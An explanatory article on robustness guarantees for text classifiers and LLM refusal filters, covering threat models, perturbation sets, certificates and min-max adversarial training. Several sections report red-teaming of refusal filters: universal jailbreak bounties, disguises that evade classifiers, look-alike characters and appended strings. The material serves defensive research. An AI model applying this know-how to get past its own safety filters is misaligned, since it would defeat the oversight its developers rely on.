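# Robustness guarantees of adversarial training for text classifiers and refusal filters

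## What does it mean to guarantee a text classifier against the worst input?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels each message as spam or legitimate. Other classifiers label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, or decide whether a news story is genuine. Engineers build most classifiers by machine learning. They collect texts with known labels and adjust the program's parameters until its labels match the known ones. They then measure its accuracy, the share of new test texts that it labels correctly.

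A text classifier that is very accurate on ordinary text can still fail badly on text that someone has reworded to fool it, as spammers do when they rewrite a message until it gets past the filter. Such a text is an adversarial example, a slightly altered version of an ordinary input that keeps its meaning for a human reader but gets the wrong label from the classifier. Adversarial training, the best-known defense, fits the classifier to the worst allowed version of each training text instead of the original. This makes training a min-max problem. People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength, so how much protection this or any other method guarantees depends on what the word means in each case.

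A refusal filter is a newer kind of text classifier that reads a user's prompt to a large language model, the model's reply or both, and decides whether to block them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes filters that read the prompt before the model runs from filters that read the prompt and reply together afterwards. A filter that sees the reply has more context and may catch an exchange whose prompt looked safe. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from the AI company Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier computes a harmfulness score after every few letters of output, and the system cuts the reply off once the score exceeds a threshold. Such filters are already in use. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an OpenAI safety system that combines refusals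 trained into the model, separate safety classifiers and offline detection of abuse.

Formally, a refusal filter differs little from a spam filter, so the same definitions cover both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats an exchange between user and assistant as a sequence labeled 1 if its content requires refusal and 0 otherwise. Under these definitions, the filter makes a mistake when it passes a harmful exchange or blocks a harmless one.

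### Tokens, scores and margins

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and does all later computation on these vectors. An attacker controls only the text, so they can replace one word with another but cannot submit a vector halfway between the embeddings of two words.

The classifier computes a score for each label from the embeddings and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The decision is correct if the margin is positive, and the larger the margin, the more the scores can change before the decision does.

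### What the sender may change

No filter can withstand unlimited rewriting, because the sender could replace the message with a different one. A guarantee therefore starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For each text $x$, the threat model defines a perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, which contains $x$ and every altered version of it that the attacker may use. The alterations might be typing errors, insertions, paraphrases or swapped words.

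*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines a list of allowed words for each position in a text, including the original word. The perturbation set contains every text formed by picking one word from each list. Its size grows exponentially with the length of the text. Among the film reviews used in the paper, the median review has $10^{31}$ possible versions, and the maximum is $10^{271}$.

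A loss is a number that measures how wrong a classifier is on an example, and the robust loss is the largest loss on any member of the example's perturbation set. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give its robust form for an arbitrary perturbation set:

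$$\ell_{\mathcal{U}}(f;(x,y)) = \mathbb{1}\{\text{there is a } z \in \mathcal{U}(x) \text{ with } f(z) \neq y\}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The zero-one robust loss is 0 only if the classifier labels every allowed version of the text correctly. A classifier that errs on one version out of $10^{31}$ has the same robust loss on that text as one that errs on all of them.

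The formula holds $y$ fixed while $z$ ranges over the whole set, so it makes sense only if the allowed changes preserve the correct label. For this reason, Jia and colleagues built their lists from near neighbours of each word in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. If a list let "good" replace "bad", the robust loss would penalise the classifier for changing its prediction in response.

### A toy spam filter

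A spam filter small enough to check by hand illustrates these definitions. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, subtracts 1.5, and flags the message as spam if the result is positive. Eight words, grouped into four pairs, have weights, and all other words count as zero. The sender may swap any of the eight for the other word in its pair but change nothing else.

| Word | Weight | Partner | Weight |
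|---|---|---|---|
| win | 1.0 | gain | 0.4 |
| free | 1.2 | complimentary | 0.3 |
| cash | 0.8 | money | 0.5 |
| now | 0.2 | today | 0.1 |

The message "Win free cash now" scores 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.7, so the filter flags it. If the label "legitimate" has a constant score of 0, the margin is also 1.7. Each of the four words has two forms, so there are 2⁴ = 16 allowed versions. The worst version, "Gain complimentary money today", uses the lower-scoring word at every position. It scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −0.2 and passes the filter. The zero-one loss on the original message is therefore 0, but the zero-one robust loss is 1.

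Only one other version gets through, "Gain complimentary money now", with a score of −0.1. A sender who picks one of the 16 versions at random therefore succeeds one time in eight, but one who knows the weights can work out which versions get through and succeed every time.

Real filters show the same gap between random and deliberate changes. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) tested a naive Bayes classifier, which also adds up word weights, on a public collection of spam and legitimate email. It correctly labelled 97.1% of the unaltered messages and 97.7% after random changes, but only 15.1% when a search program chose the changes. On the same task, the accuracy of a neural network that reads the words in order fell from 99.1% to 39.8%. Across their text experiments, the search replaced about a tenth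 of the words on average, and human readers sorted the altered texts about as well as the originals.

### Failed attacks, certificates and averages

The weakest robustness claim is that every attack anyone tried failed. In a large test of this sort, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on the great majority of queries in a domain. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, although participants did extract some harmful information.

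That is good evidence of how hard the filter was for those people to beat in that time, but it doesn't show what an untried prompt would do. When Cunningham and colleagues later tested a system with the same two-classifier design, they counted 13 serious failures in about 695,000 queries. Four of these were strategies that got answers to every target question, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. This illustrates the point in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) that tests against known cases guarantee nothing about perturbations outside the test. It does not refute the 2025 result, because the system and the questions were different. Even with the toy filter, a tester who tries three different versions of "Win free cash now" at random has a 65% chance of missing both versions that pass.

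A much stronger claim is that no allowed attack exists for a given input. A proof of this claim is called a certificate. It shows that the classifier makes the same decision on every version in the perturbation set, including versions nobody has thought to try. For example, the message "Win cash now, win free cash" scores 3.5 on the toy filter. The largest possible drop comes from swapping all six words for their lighter partners, which lowers the score by 2.8 to 0.7, and the filter still flags the message. Six subtractions therefore prove that the filter flags all 64 versions. For "Win free cash now", the largest possible drop is 1.9, which exceeds the margin of 1.7, so no certificate can exist.

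This shortcut works because the toy filter only adds up weights, so each word's worst replacement does not depend on the other words. In a neural network the words interact. For common types of network, deciding exactly whether any allowed change alters the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Practical certifiers therefore do not always answer this question exactly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, and incomplete if it may fail to certify an input that has none. A crude certifier for the toy filter could assume that every word lowers the score by the largest drop in the table, 0.9. For "Win cash now, win free cash" it would compute a total drop of 5.4 against a margin of 3.5 and return no certificate.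 The message is nevertheless robust, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong about an input may be provably wrong throughout the perturbation set. For example, a spam message that contains none of the eight listed words scores −1.5 on the toy filter and has no allowed alterations, so it is certified as legitimate mail. Brau and colleagues also separate robustness from the ability to prove it. A network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier is easy to certify but may have tiny margins.

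Both failed attacks and certificates concern particular texts. Someone about to install a filter cares more about future messages, and wants to know that few of them can be attacked successfully. Suppose that messages and their correct labels come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Hanneke and Shaeiri define the robust error as the average zero-one robust loss over $\mathcal{D}$, which is the probability that a randomly drawn message has at least one allowed version that the filter labels wrongly. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

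A claim about the average leaves individual messages exposed. With a robust error of 2%, about 20,000 of every million messages have a version that the filter gets wrong. This probability is for messages drawn from the distribution, before anyone alters them. An attacker who can also choose the starting message may look for one of the 20,000, so a small robust error protects less against that attacker than the percentage suggests.

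### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

With $10^{31}$ versions of a single film review, nobody can measure robust accuracy by trying them all. Two quantities that testers can measure enclose it. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after particular attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a certifier also finds a certificate. On any one test set,

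$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an input that is certified and that the classifier labels correctly has a zero-one robust loss of 0. It may be strict because an incomplete certifier fails to certify some robust inputs. The right-hand inequality holds because the classifier labels an input with a robust loss of 0 correctly under every allowed attack, including those in the test. Accuracy under attack therefore never understates robust accuracy, but it may overstate it, because a better search could find successful attacks that the test missed.

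Jia and colleagues measured both bounds on 1,000 film reviews, for classifiers trained in three ways. Standard training used the original reviews. Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each review. Robust training minimised a provable upper bound on the robust loss. The table gives the results, in per cent, for a model that averages the word vectors and for a convolutional network, which reads short runs of neighbouring words.

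| Training | Model | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Averaging | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Standard | Convolutional | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Data augmentation | Averaging | 3.5 | 34.6 |
| Data augmentation | Convolutional | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Robust | Averaging | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| Robust | Convolutional | 74.2 | 75.0 |

For the robustly trained convolutional network, the two bounds are less than a percentage point apart, so its robust accuracy on these reviews is known almost exactly. For the same kind of network trained with data augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues leave open whether this gap exists because the attack misses failures that a stronger one would find or because the certifier is too loose for a model trained without it.

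Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on the original distribution is a lower bound on expected accuracy under attack, for inputs made of real numbers and changes of limited size. The proof assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. It doesn't otherwise depend on the shape of the perturbation set, so the argument also applies to lists of substitute words.

The theorem concerns the whole distribution, but a tester has only a sample. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality for getting from one to the other. If $n$ test texts are drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and were not used in training, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the certified accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$ is at least the measured value minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 1,000 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. The measured 74.2% therefore implies,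 with 95% confidence, a certified accuracy of at least 70.3% on new reviews from the same source.

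## How is the attacker defined when the input is text?

The certificates that Jia and colleagues computed hold against an attacker who replaces words with listed substitutes, but not against one who misspells a word or adds a sentence. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the threat model behind it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences had not described their attackers precisely. They say a proper description covers the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, how often they may query it, which inputs they may submit, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

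### Goal, knowledge and queries

Some attacks need one particular wrong label, while others succeed with any wrong label. A refusal filter has only two labels, so this distinction disappears and the direction of the error matters instead. The attacker usually wants a harmful text to pass, in which case only the robust loss on harmful texts is relevant. An attacker could also try to get harmless texts blocked. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a prompt filter, warns that a defence that suppresses many responses can itself amount to a denial-of-service attack.

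The attacker has to get past the filter and also get a useful reply from the model. *DoubtProbe* (2026) instructs its human judges to label a reply harmful only if it materially assists the harmful request, whatever its surface wording. The need for a useful reply limits how far an attacker can disguise a prompt. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, a set of hard science questions under two disguises of a kind that can evade an older filter. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. They found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

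*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, separates white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only submit prompts, read the replies and try again. *AlcaTRAz* groups attackers by what they know about the defence. Some don't know that a filter exists, some know that it exists but not its rule, and some know the rule and optimise against it. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they test only attackers unaware of the filter, and the paper claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule.

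The attacker's knowledge and number of queries don't affect the robust loss, which is a maximum over the perturbation set. A certificate therefore holds against any attacker who stays inside that set, whatever they know and however many queries they make. Accuracy under attack does depend on both. On the toy spam filter, a sender who knows the weights needs one attempt to get "Win free cash now" through, while one who tries the 15 altered versions in random order needs about 5.3 on average.

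*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people needed 10.9 queries on average to fool a classifier by swapping words, while some search programs needed thousands. The attacker's skill and effort also matter. Participants in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one of Cunningham and colleagues' later systems, and no single strategy got it to answer every target question as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

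In the min-max problem, the defender first fixes the classifier's parameters, and the attacker then responds to them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender's task is much easier when the attacker moves first. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. The defender has the same advantage in a test that replays old jailbreaks.

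### What the attacker may submit

Under the tightest rule that Gilmer and colleagues consider, the attacker starts with a message drawn from the ordinary distribution and can make only changes that no human could detect. A looser rule allows any change that preserves the content. Under other rules the attacker writes the whole input, which may have to look genuine to a human, may have to carry some required content, or may be anything. The difference matters even for spam, because some spammers need to deliver a particular message while others only need some advertisement for the product to arrive.

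Research on word substitution assumes that the attacker preserves the content of a given message. Someone attacking a refusal filter can instead use any prompt that gets an answer to the harmful question. The prompt need not look natural, since no other human has to read it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case in which viewers of an illegally streamed boxing match tolerate obvious cropping because they want to watch the fight.

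### Why a norm ball does not suit text

An image is a list of $d$ pixel values, so it is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The usual perturbation set for images is a norm ball, which contains every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \{z : \lVert z - x \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With $p = \infty$, for example, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees the same picture, so the label stays correct.

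A tokeniser gives each token a number, but token 512 is no closer in meaning to token 513 than to token 90,000. For this reason, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) note in *Text-CRS* that the usual numerical norms cannot directly measure the distance between texts. Counting the positions at which two texts differ treats replacing "good" with "fine" the same as replacing it with "terrible". Inserting one word at the front also shifts all the others, so almost every position differs.

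Distance between embeddings is a more promising measure, but it depends on which embeddings one uses, and almost all the points in a ball around a word's vector represent no word. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, object that a perturbed representation may not correspond to any plausible text. They replace the ball with a graph in which each permitted change is an arrow with a cost, possibly in money, and the cost of reaching a text is the total along the lowest-cost path to it. Kuleshov and colleagues let the user supply the distance functions and a limit for each. For text, they require that the averaged word vectors of the original and altered versions be close and that a language model give both versions similar probabilities. Both frameworks are general because they leave the choice of distance to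 the user, so two researchers can apply the same framework to the same text and get different perturbation sets.

### Six perturbation sets and their sizes

In the table, $x = x_1 \dots x_n$ is the original text and $z$ is an altered version. $S(x,i)$ is the list of words allowed at position $i$, and $x \cdot s$ means $x$ followed by the string $s$. The edit distance $\mathrm{lev}(x,z)$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn $x$ into $z$. $M(x,z)$ is 1 if a judge decides the two texts have the same meaning, and $H(z)$ is 1 if the prompt $z$ is a request for harmful content.

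| Perturbation set | Condition on $z$ | Size in an example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | $z_i \in S(x,i)$ for every $i$ | $10^{31}$ for the median film review | Inserting, deleting or moving words |
| Budget of $k$ words | As above, with $z_i \neq x_i$ for at most $k$ positions | $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ for 100 words, 8 alternatives each, $k = 5$ | The same swaps in more than $k$ places |
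| Edit distance | $\mathrm{lev}(x,z) \leq r$ | At most 18,995 for 100 characters, $r = 1$ | Most synonyms and all longer rewording |
| Appended string | $z = x \cdot s$, with $s$ at most $L$ tokens long | About $10^{100}$ for $L = 20$ and 100,000 tokens | Any change to the original words |
| Paraphrase | $M(x,z) = 1$ | No agreed count | Anything the judge rejects |
| Free choice | $H(z) = 1$, with $z$ at most $N$ tokens long | Up to about $10^{5000}$ for $N = 1{,}000$ and 100,000 tokens | Attacks that do not go through the prompt |

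Jia and colleagues built their word lists in two steps. For each word, they took the eight nearest neighbours in the vector space that keeps antonyms apart and discarded any beyond a distance threshold. They then used a language model to compare each replacement with the original word, given the six words on either side, and removed replacements that lowered the log-probability by more than 5. They applied this second step only in testing. They trained the classifier against all the neighbours from the first step so that it would not specialise in one language model's choices.

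Jia and colleagues also had to fix the lists of allowed substitutes in advance, because a proof about every member of the perturbation set requires a definite set. The search procedure they adapted changed one word at a time and recomputed the neighbours and probabilities from the altered text, which made the set hard to define. One swap could allow or forbid another, and the same word could change several times and drift away from its original meaning. They report that if neighbours of neighbours count as equivalent, and so on without limit, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fall into one class, which contains "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". To avoid these problems, they computed all the lists from the original text and allowed one swap per position.

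A budget of $k$ word changes greatly shrinks the set of texts the attacker can choose from. A text of 100 words with eight alternatives for each word has $9^{100}$, or about $10^{95}$, versions, but only about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ if at most five words may change. On the toy filter, the two most damaging swaps in "Win free cash now" replace "free" and "win". They lower the score by 1.5, to 0.2, and the filter still flags the message. A third swap, "money" for "cash", lowers the score to −0.1, and the message passes. The filter is therefore robust on this message for $k = 2$ but not for $k = 3$, and a real spammer could make the third swap.

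An attacker limited to edit distance 1, given a string of 100 characters over an alphabet of 95, can substitute a character in 100 × 94 = 9,400 ways and delete one in at most 100. Inserting a character just before or just after an identical one gives the same string, so insertions produce 101 × 94 + 1 = 9,495 different strings. The total is at most 18,995, few enough for a program to try them all. At distance 2 there are more than $10^8$.

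Edit-distance and word-swap limits allow different attacks. Replacing "free" with "complimentary" is one swap but takes 12 character edits. A single wrong letter, however, turns "free" into a word outside the toy filter's vocabulary, which removes its full weight of 1.2. With one typo each in "free" and "win", the message scores −0.5 and passes, although no two permitted word swaps could get it through.

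The size of an attack set is also a poor guide to how hard it is to defend against. The toy filter gives every listed word a positive weight and every other word zero, so appending words can never lower the score. A flagged message stays flagged after any of the $10^{100}$ suffixes, but two of the 16 versions made by swapping words pass. Letting the attacker insert the string anywhere between the words of $x$ multiplies the number of possibilities by at most $n + 1$, and the toy filter is still safe. Zhang and colleagues also treat reordering and deletion as separate operations, and a filter that adds up weights can be affected by deletion but not by reordering.

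Free choice differs from the other five because the set does not depend on any original text. Even under free choice, *SoK* assumes that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model or write the opening of its reply, and *AlcaTRAz* excludes fine-tuning and direct manipulation of the model's internal representations.

### Do the allowed changes preserve the label?

The robust loss assumes that every allowed change preserves the label. If a change alters the correct label, adversarial training pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a negative review in which a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, "some of the worst writing" became "some of the toughest writing". The rest of that review is still negative, but the altered phrase alone might not be.

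Nobody can read $10^{31}$ versions, so researchers show people a sample, usually of texts that fooled a classifier. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge over 3,000 film and service reviews, some altered by nine search programs. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points.

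Agreement varied widely between programs. It was 55.4%, barely better than guessing, for two that used a language model to propose replacements. For the search that Jia and colleagues used, it was 84.2%, which did not differ significantly from the figure for the original texts. This is the best available support for the assumption behind their lists, but it is an average over the texts that one search found, and the robust loss requires the label to hold for every version.

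Other checks gave lower numbers, partly because they tested whether the meaning stayed the same, which is a stricter test than whether the label did. Replacing "dull" with "slow" in a film review, for example, changes the meaning but not the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommended asking people to rate whether a change preserves the meaning, on a scale of 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4. *BERT is Robust!* (2021) asked paid workers a similar question about single substitutions, and for every attack in the study, they tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning.

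*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the worst result. Human judges found that only 7% of its altered texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All the judged texts came from one dataset and 96% targeted an adversarially trained classifier, so they are not typical. The search may have had to change the original texts more to fool that classifier.

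A language model can judge far more pairs than people can, but its verdicts also need checking. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates reworded texts, reports edit distance alongside its model judge's verdicts, because a judge's approval proves nothing when the texts are nearly identical. Rewrites by a language model had a median edit distance of up to 0.52, where 0 means no change, and the judge still classified them as the same question. It gave low same-meaning rates to texts with altered characters, even though a reader can recover the meaning. A paraphrase set filtered by such a judge would leave out many misspellings that people understand.

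A small edit distance does not guarantee that the label stays the same either, since changing one letter turns "now" into "not". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which trains a text encoder to resist character changes, therefore forbids edits that create a new English word. Appending text to a harmful request generally leaves it harmful, but a harmless prompt becomes harmful if the added text is itself a harmful request.

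### Characters and tokens

A person types characters, the computer stores each as a numerical code, and a tokeniser groups them into the tokens that the model takes as input. A small change at one of these levels may be large at another. One wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, so a guarantee against replacing one token may not cover a single typing error.

Some changes are invisible to a human reader. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) lists look-alike characters among the known ways of altering text. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", for example, look the same but have different codes, and the tokeniser treats them differently. Look-alike characters also enlarge the alphabet available to the attacker. If it grows from 95 characters to the roughly 150,000 in the Unicode standard, the 100-character string has about 30 million neighbours at edit distance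 1.

Different sequences of tokens can also spell the same text. The attacker submits text and the tokeniser divides it into tokens, so the $10^{100}$ suffixes of 20 tokens correspond to fewer distinct texts.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left character changes out of their study because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. The first reason is a good one when the attacker needs to convince a human reader, as with fake reviews, but it is weaker for a prompt that only a machine will read. A filter could correct spelling and replace look-alikes before it classifies anything, but a guarantee would then have to cover the correction program and the classifier together.

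### Universal attacks

Developers of refusal filters seldom promise to stop every harmful prompt. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes safeguards meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, specifically help with long, end-to-end processes. It states that the safeguards are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks, which work only on some questions.

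Sharma and colleagues assume the attacker is a non-expert who wants a model to supply expertise. This attacker cannot check scientific claims, so the answers have to be reliably accurate. They also need help with most of the many steps in a complex process, in more detail than general knowledge provides. An attack that extracts one answer and fails on the next nine is therefore of little use to them.

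To put the definition in symbols, let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be harmful questions in one domain, and let $a$ be a strategy that turns a question $q$ into a prompt $a(q)$. Its success rate is

$$u(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{a(q_j) \text{ obtains an answer with the required detail}\}.$$

The strategy is universal if $u(a)$ reaches some high threshold. Developers set the threshold and the required detail differently. Sharma and colleagues refer to "the vast majority" of queries, while an Anthropic safeguards document refers to "the majority of questions within a domain". In tests, Cunningham and colleagues recorded a high-risk vulnerability when an attack answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to that of an unguarded model, no participant answered more than six of the ten questions,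 which is a majority but hardly a vast majority.

The absence of a universal attack is a much weaker property than robustness on each question. The robust loss lets the attacker choose a different alteration for every text, whereas a universal attack must use the same strategy throughout. If each of ten questions has its own successful prompt but no strategy works on more than one question, the filter fails on all ten by the robust loss but has no universal attack. The distinction is less clear when strategies can be automated, as Sharma and colleagues allow, because a program that searches for a new prompt for each question might count as a single strategy.

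A universal attack also spreads easily, because people who could never have found it can copy it. In one risk report, Anthropic therefore assesses publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks separately from other variants of the threat. Limiting an attacker's knowledge and queries offers little protection against someone who copies a published prompt, because another person has already done the search.

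## What does solving the min-max problem guarantee?

Many early defences against adversarial examples targeted particular attacks, and a classifier that stops one attack may fail against the next. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the guarantee they wanted. They fixed the set of changes that a classifier should withstand, wrote down what withstanding all of them means, and then looked for a training method to match. In the notation used above, their problem is

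$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{z \in \mathcal{U}(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation searches each text's perturbation set for the version with the largest loss. The outer minimisation finds the parameters that make the average of these largest losses as small as possible. Nobody has the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so in practice engineers average over the training texts.

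Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published an article on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. It is also the basis of robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for the plan with the best worst-case result over the allowed values of the unknown quantities.

Training cannot use the zero-one loss directly. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, so the zero-one loss stays the same and cannot be used to determine which way to adjust the parameters. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count of errors. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. With two labels and a margin of $m$, $p$ is $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

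### From a small loss to a guarantee

A two-class filter chooses the label to which it gives a probability above one half, so it labels a text correctly exactly when its cross-entropy on that text is below $-\ln(1/2) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If the largest cross-entropy in the perturbation set is below this threshold, the filter labels every allowed version of the text correctly.

On the toy spam filter, the worst version of "Win cash now, win free cash" has a margin of 0.7 and a loss of 0.403, so the message is safe. The worst version of "Win free cash now" has a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.798, which is above the threshold.

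Training controls only the average robust loss, but a small average limits how many messages are open to attack. Suppose that a share $s$ of the messages have at least one version that the filter gets wrong. Each of these has a robust loss of at least 0.693, and no message has a negative loss, so by Markov's inequality the average is at least $0.693s$. An average of 0.1 therefore leaves at most 0.1/0.693 = 14.4% of those messages open to attack. To lower the limit to 1%, the average would have to fall below 0.007.

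The argument also holds for more than two labels, because a classifier that chooses a wrong label assigns the correct one a probability of at most one half. The bound usually overestimates the true share of vulnerable messages, which reaches 14.4% only if every vulnerable message has a worst loss of exactly 0.693 and every other message has a worst loss of zero.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. One is that the perturbation set contains the changes attackers will make. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, while an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they raised the limit slightly above 0.3, the network's accuracy under attack fell sharply.

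The average must also come from the true inner maximum or an upper bound on it, and it must be small. Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem does not ensure that it is small. For example, a spam message and a legitimate one might both be reworded into the same text. If the filter gives that text a probability $p$ of being spam, the two losses are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$. No choice of parameters can bring their average below 0.693, its value at $p = 1/2$, so even the best possible filter has no guarantee that covers both messages.

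A classifier may also be too simple to reach a small loss. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. Larger networks reached lower robust losses.

### Estimating the worst loss from below and from above

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). For images, PGD starts at a random point in the perturbation set, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back into the set if the step has left it. It repeats this a fixed number of times and returns the loss at the final point. Words have no such gradient to follow, so text needs other searches. Every search returns the loss of some member of the set, which may be below the true maximum but can't be above it.

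A two-class filter is vulnerable if a search finds a loss above 0.693, but a lower loss does not prove the filter safe. On "Win free cash now", a search that stops after the two most damaging swaps finds a loss of 0.598, although a third swap gets the message past the filter.

An over-estimate works the other way. For "Win cash now, win free cash", the exact calculation subtracts 0.1 for the swap of "now". A certifier that carelessly subtracts 0.3 instead would conclude that the margin is at least 0.5 and the loss at most 0.474. Both figures are too pessimistic, but 0.474 is still below 0.693, so they prove that the message is safe. If $\underline{R}$ is the loss that a search finds, $R$ the true maximum and $\overline{R}$ an over-estimate, then

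$$\underline{R} \leq R \leq \overline{R}, \qquad \overline{R} < \ln 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no allowed change flips the decision.}$$

If training reduces the average over-estimate of the worst-case loss to 0.1, the 14.4% limit is also proved. An average of 0.1 from a search does not prove it. Jia and colleagues' robust training minimised an over-estimate, which is why certifiers could confirm so much of the model's robustness.

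If the search badly under-estimates the worst-case loss, training can widen the gap, because the parameters adapt to the search. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Its accuracy was 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD. The training loss had become small because the one-step search no longer found the inputs that still fooled the network.

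### How good was PGD's estimate?

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes much closer to the true maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The runs ended at many local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

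This is good evidence that restarting PGD gains little, but it doesn't rule out a much higher maximum in a small region that none of the runs reached, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even 100,000 starting points sample its perturbation set very thinly.

Their accuracy figures were nevertheless a large advance in 2017. The MNIST network correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits, 93.2% after one run of PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% after PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel could change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty.

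The CIFAR-10 result also shows that the network's robust loss was far from small. The network misclassified 54.2% of the test images under PGD, and each of those images had a robust loss of at least 0.693, so the average over the test set was at least 0.376.

Image classifiers have improved since then but remain vulnerable. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, compared leading CIFAR-10 models under the same limit on pixel changes. The best, a network from 2023, kept 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. That is 25 percentage points above the 2017 figure, which came from a weaker test. The network still misclassified nearly three in ten images, either before or after the attack.

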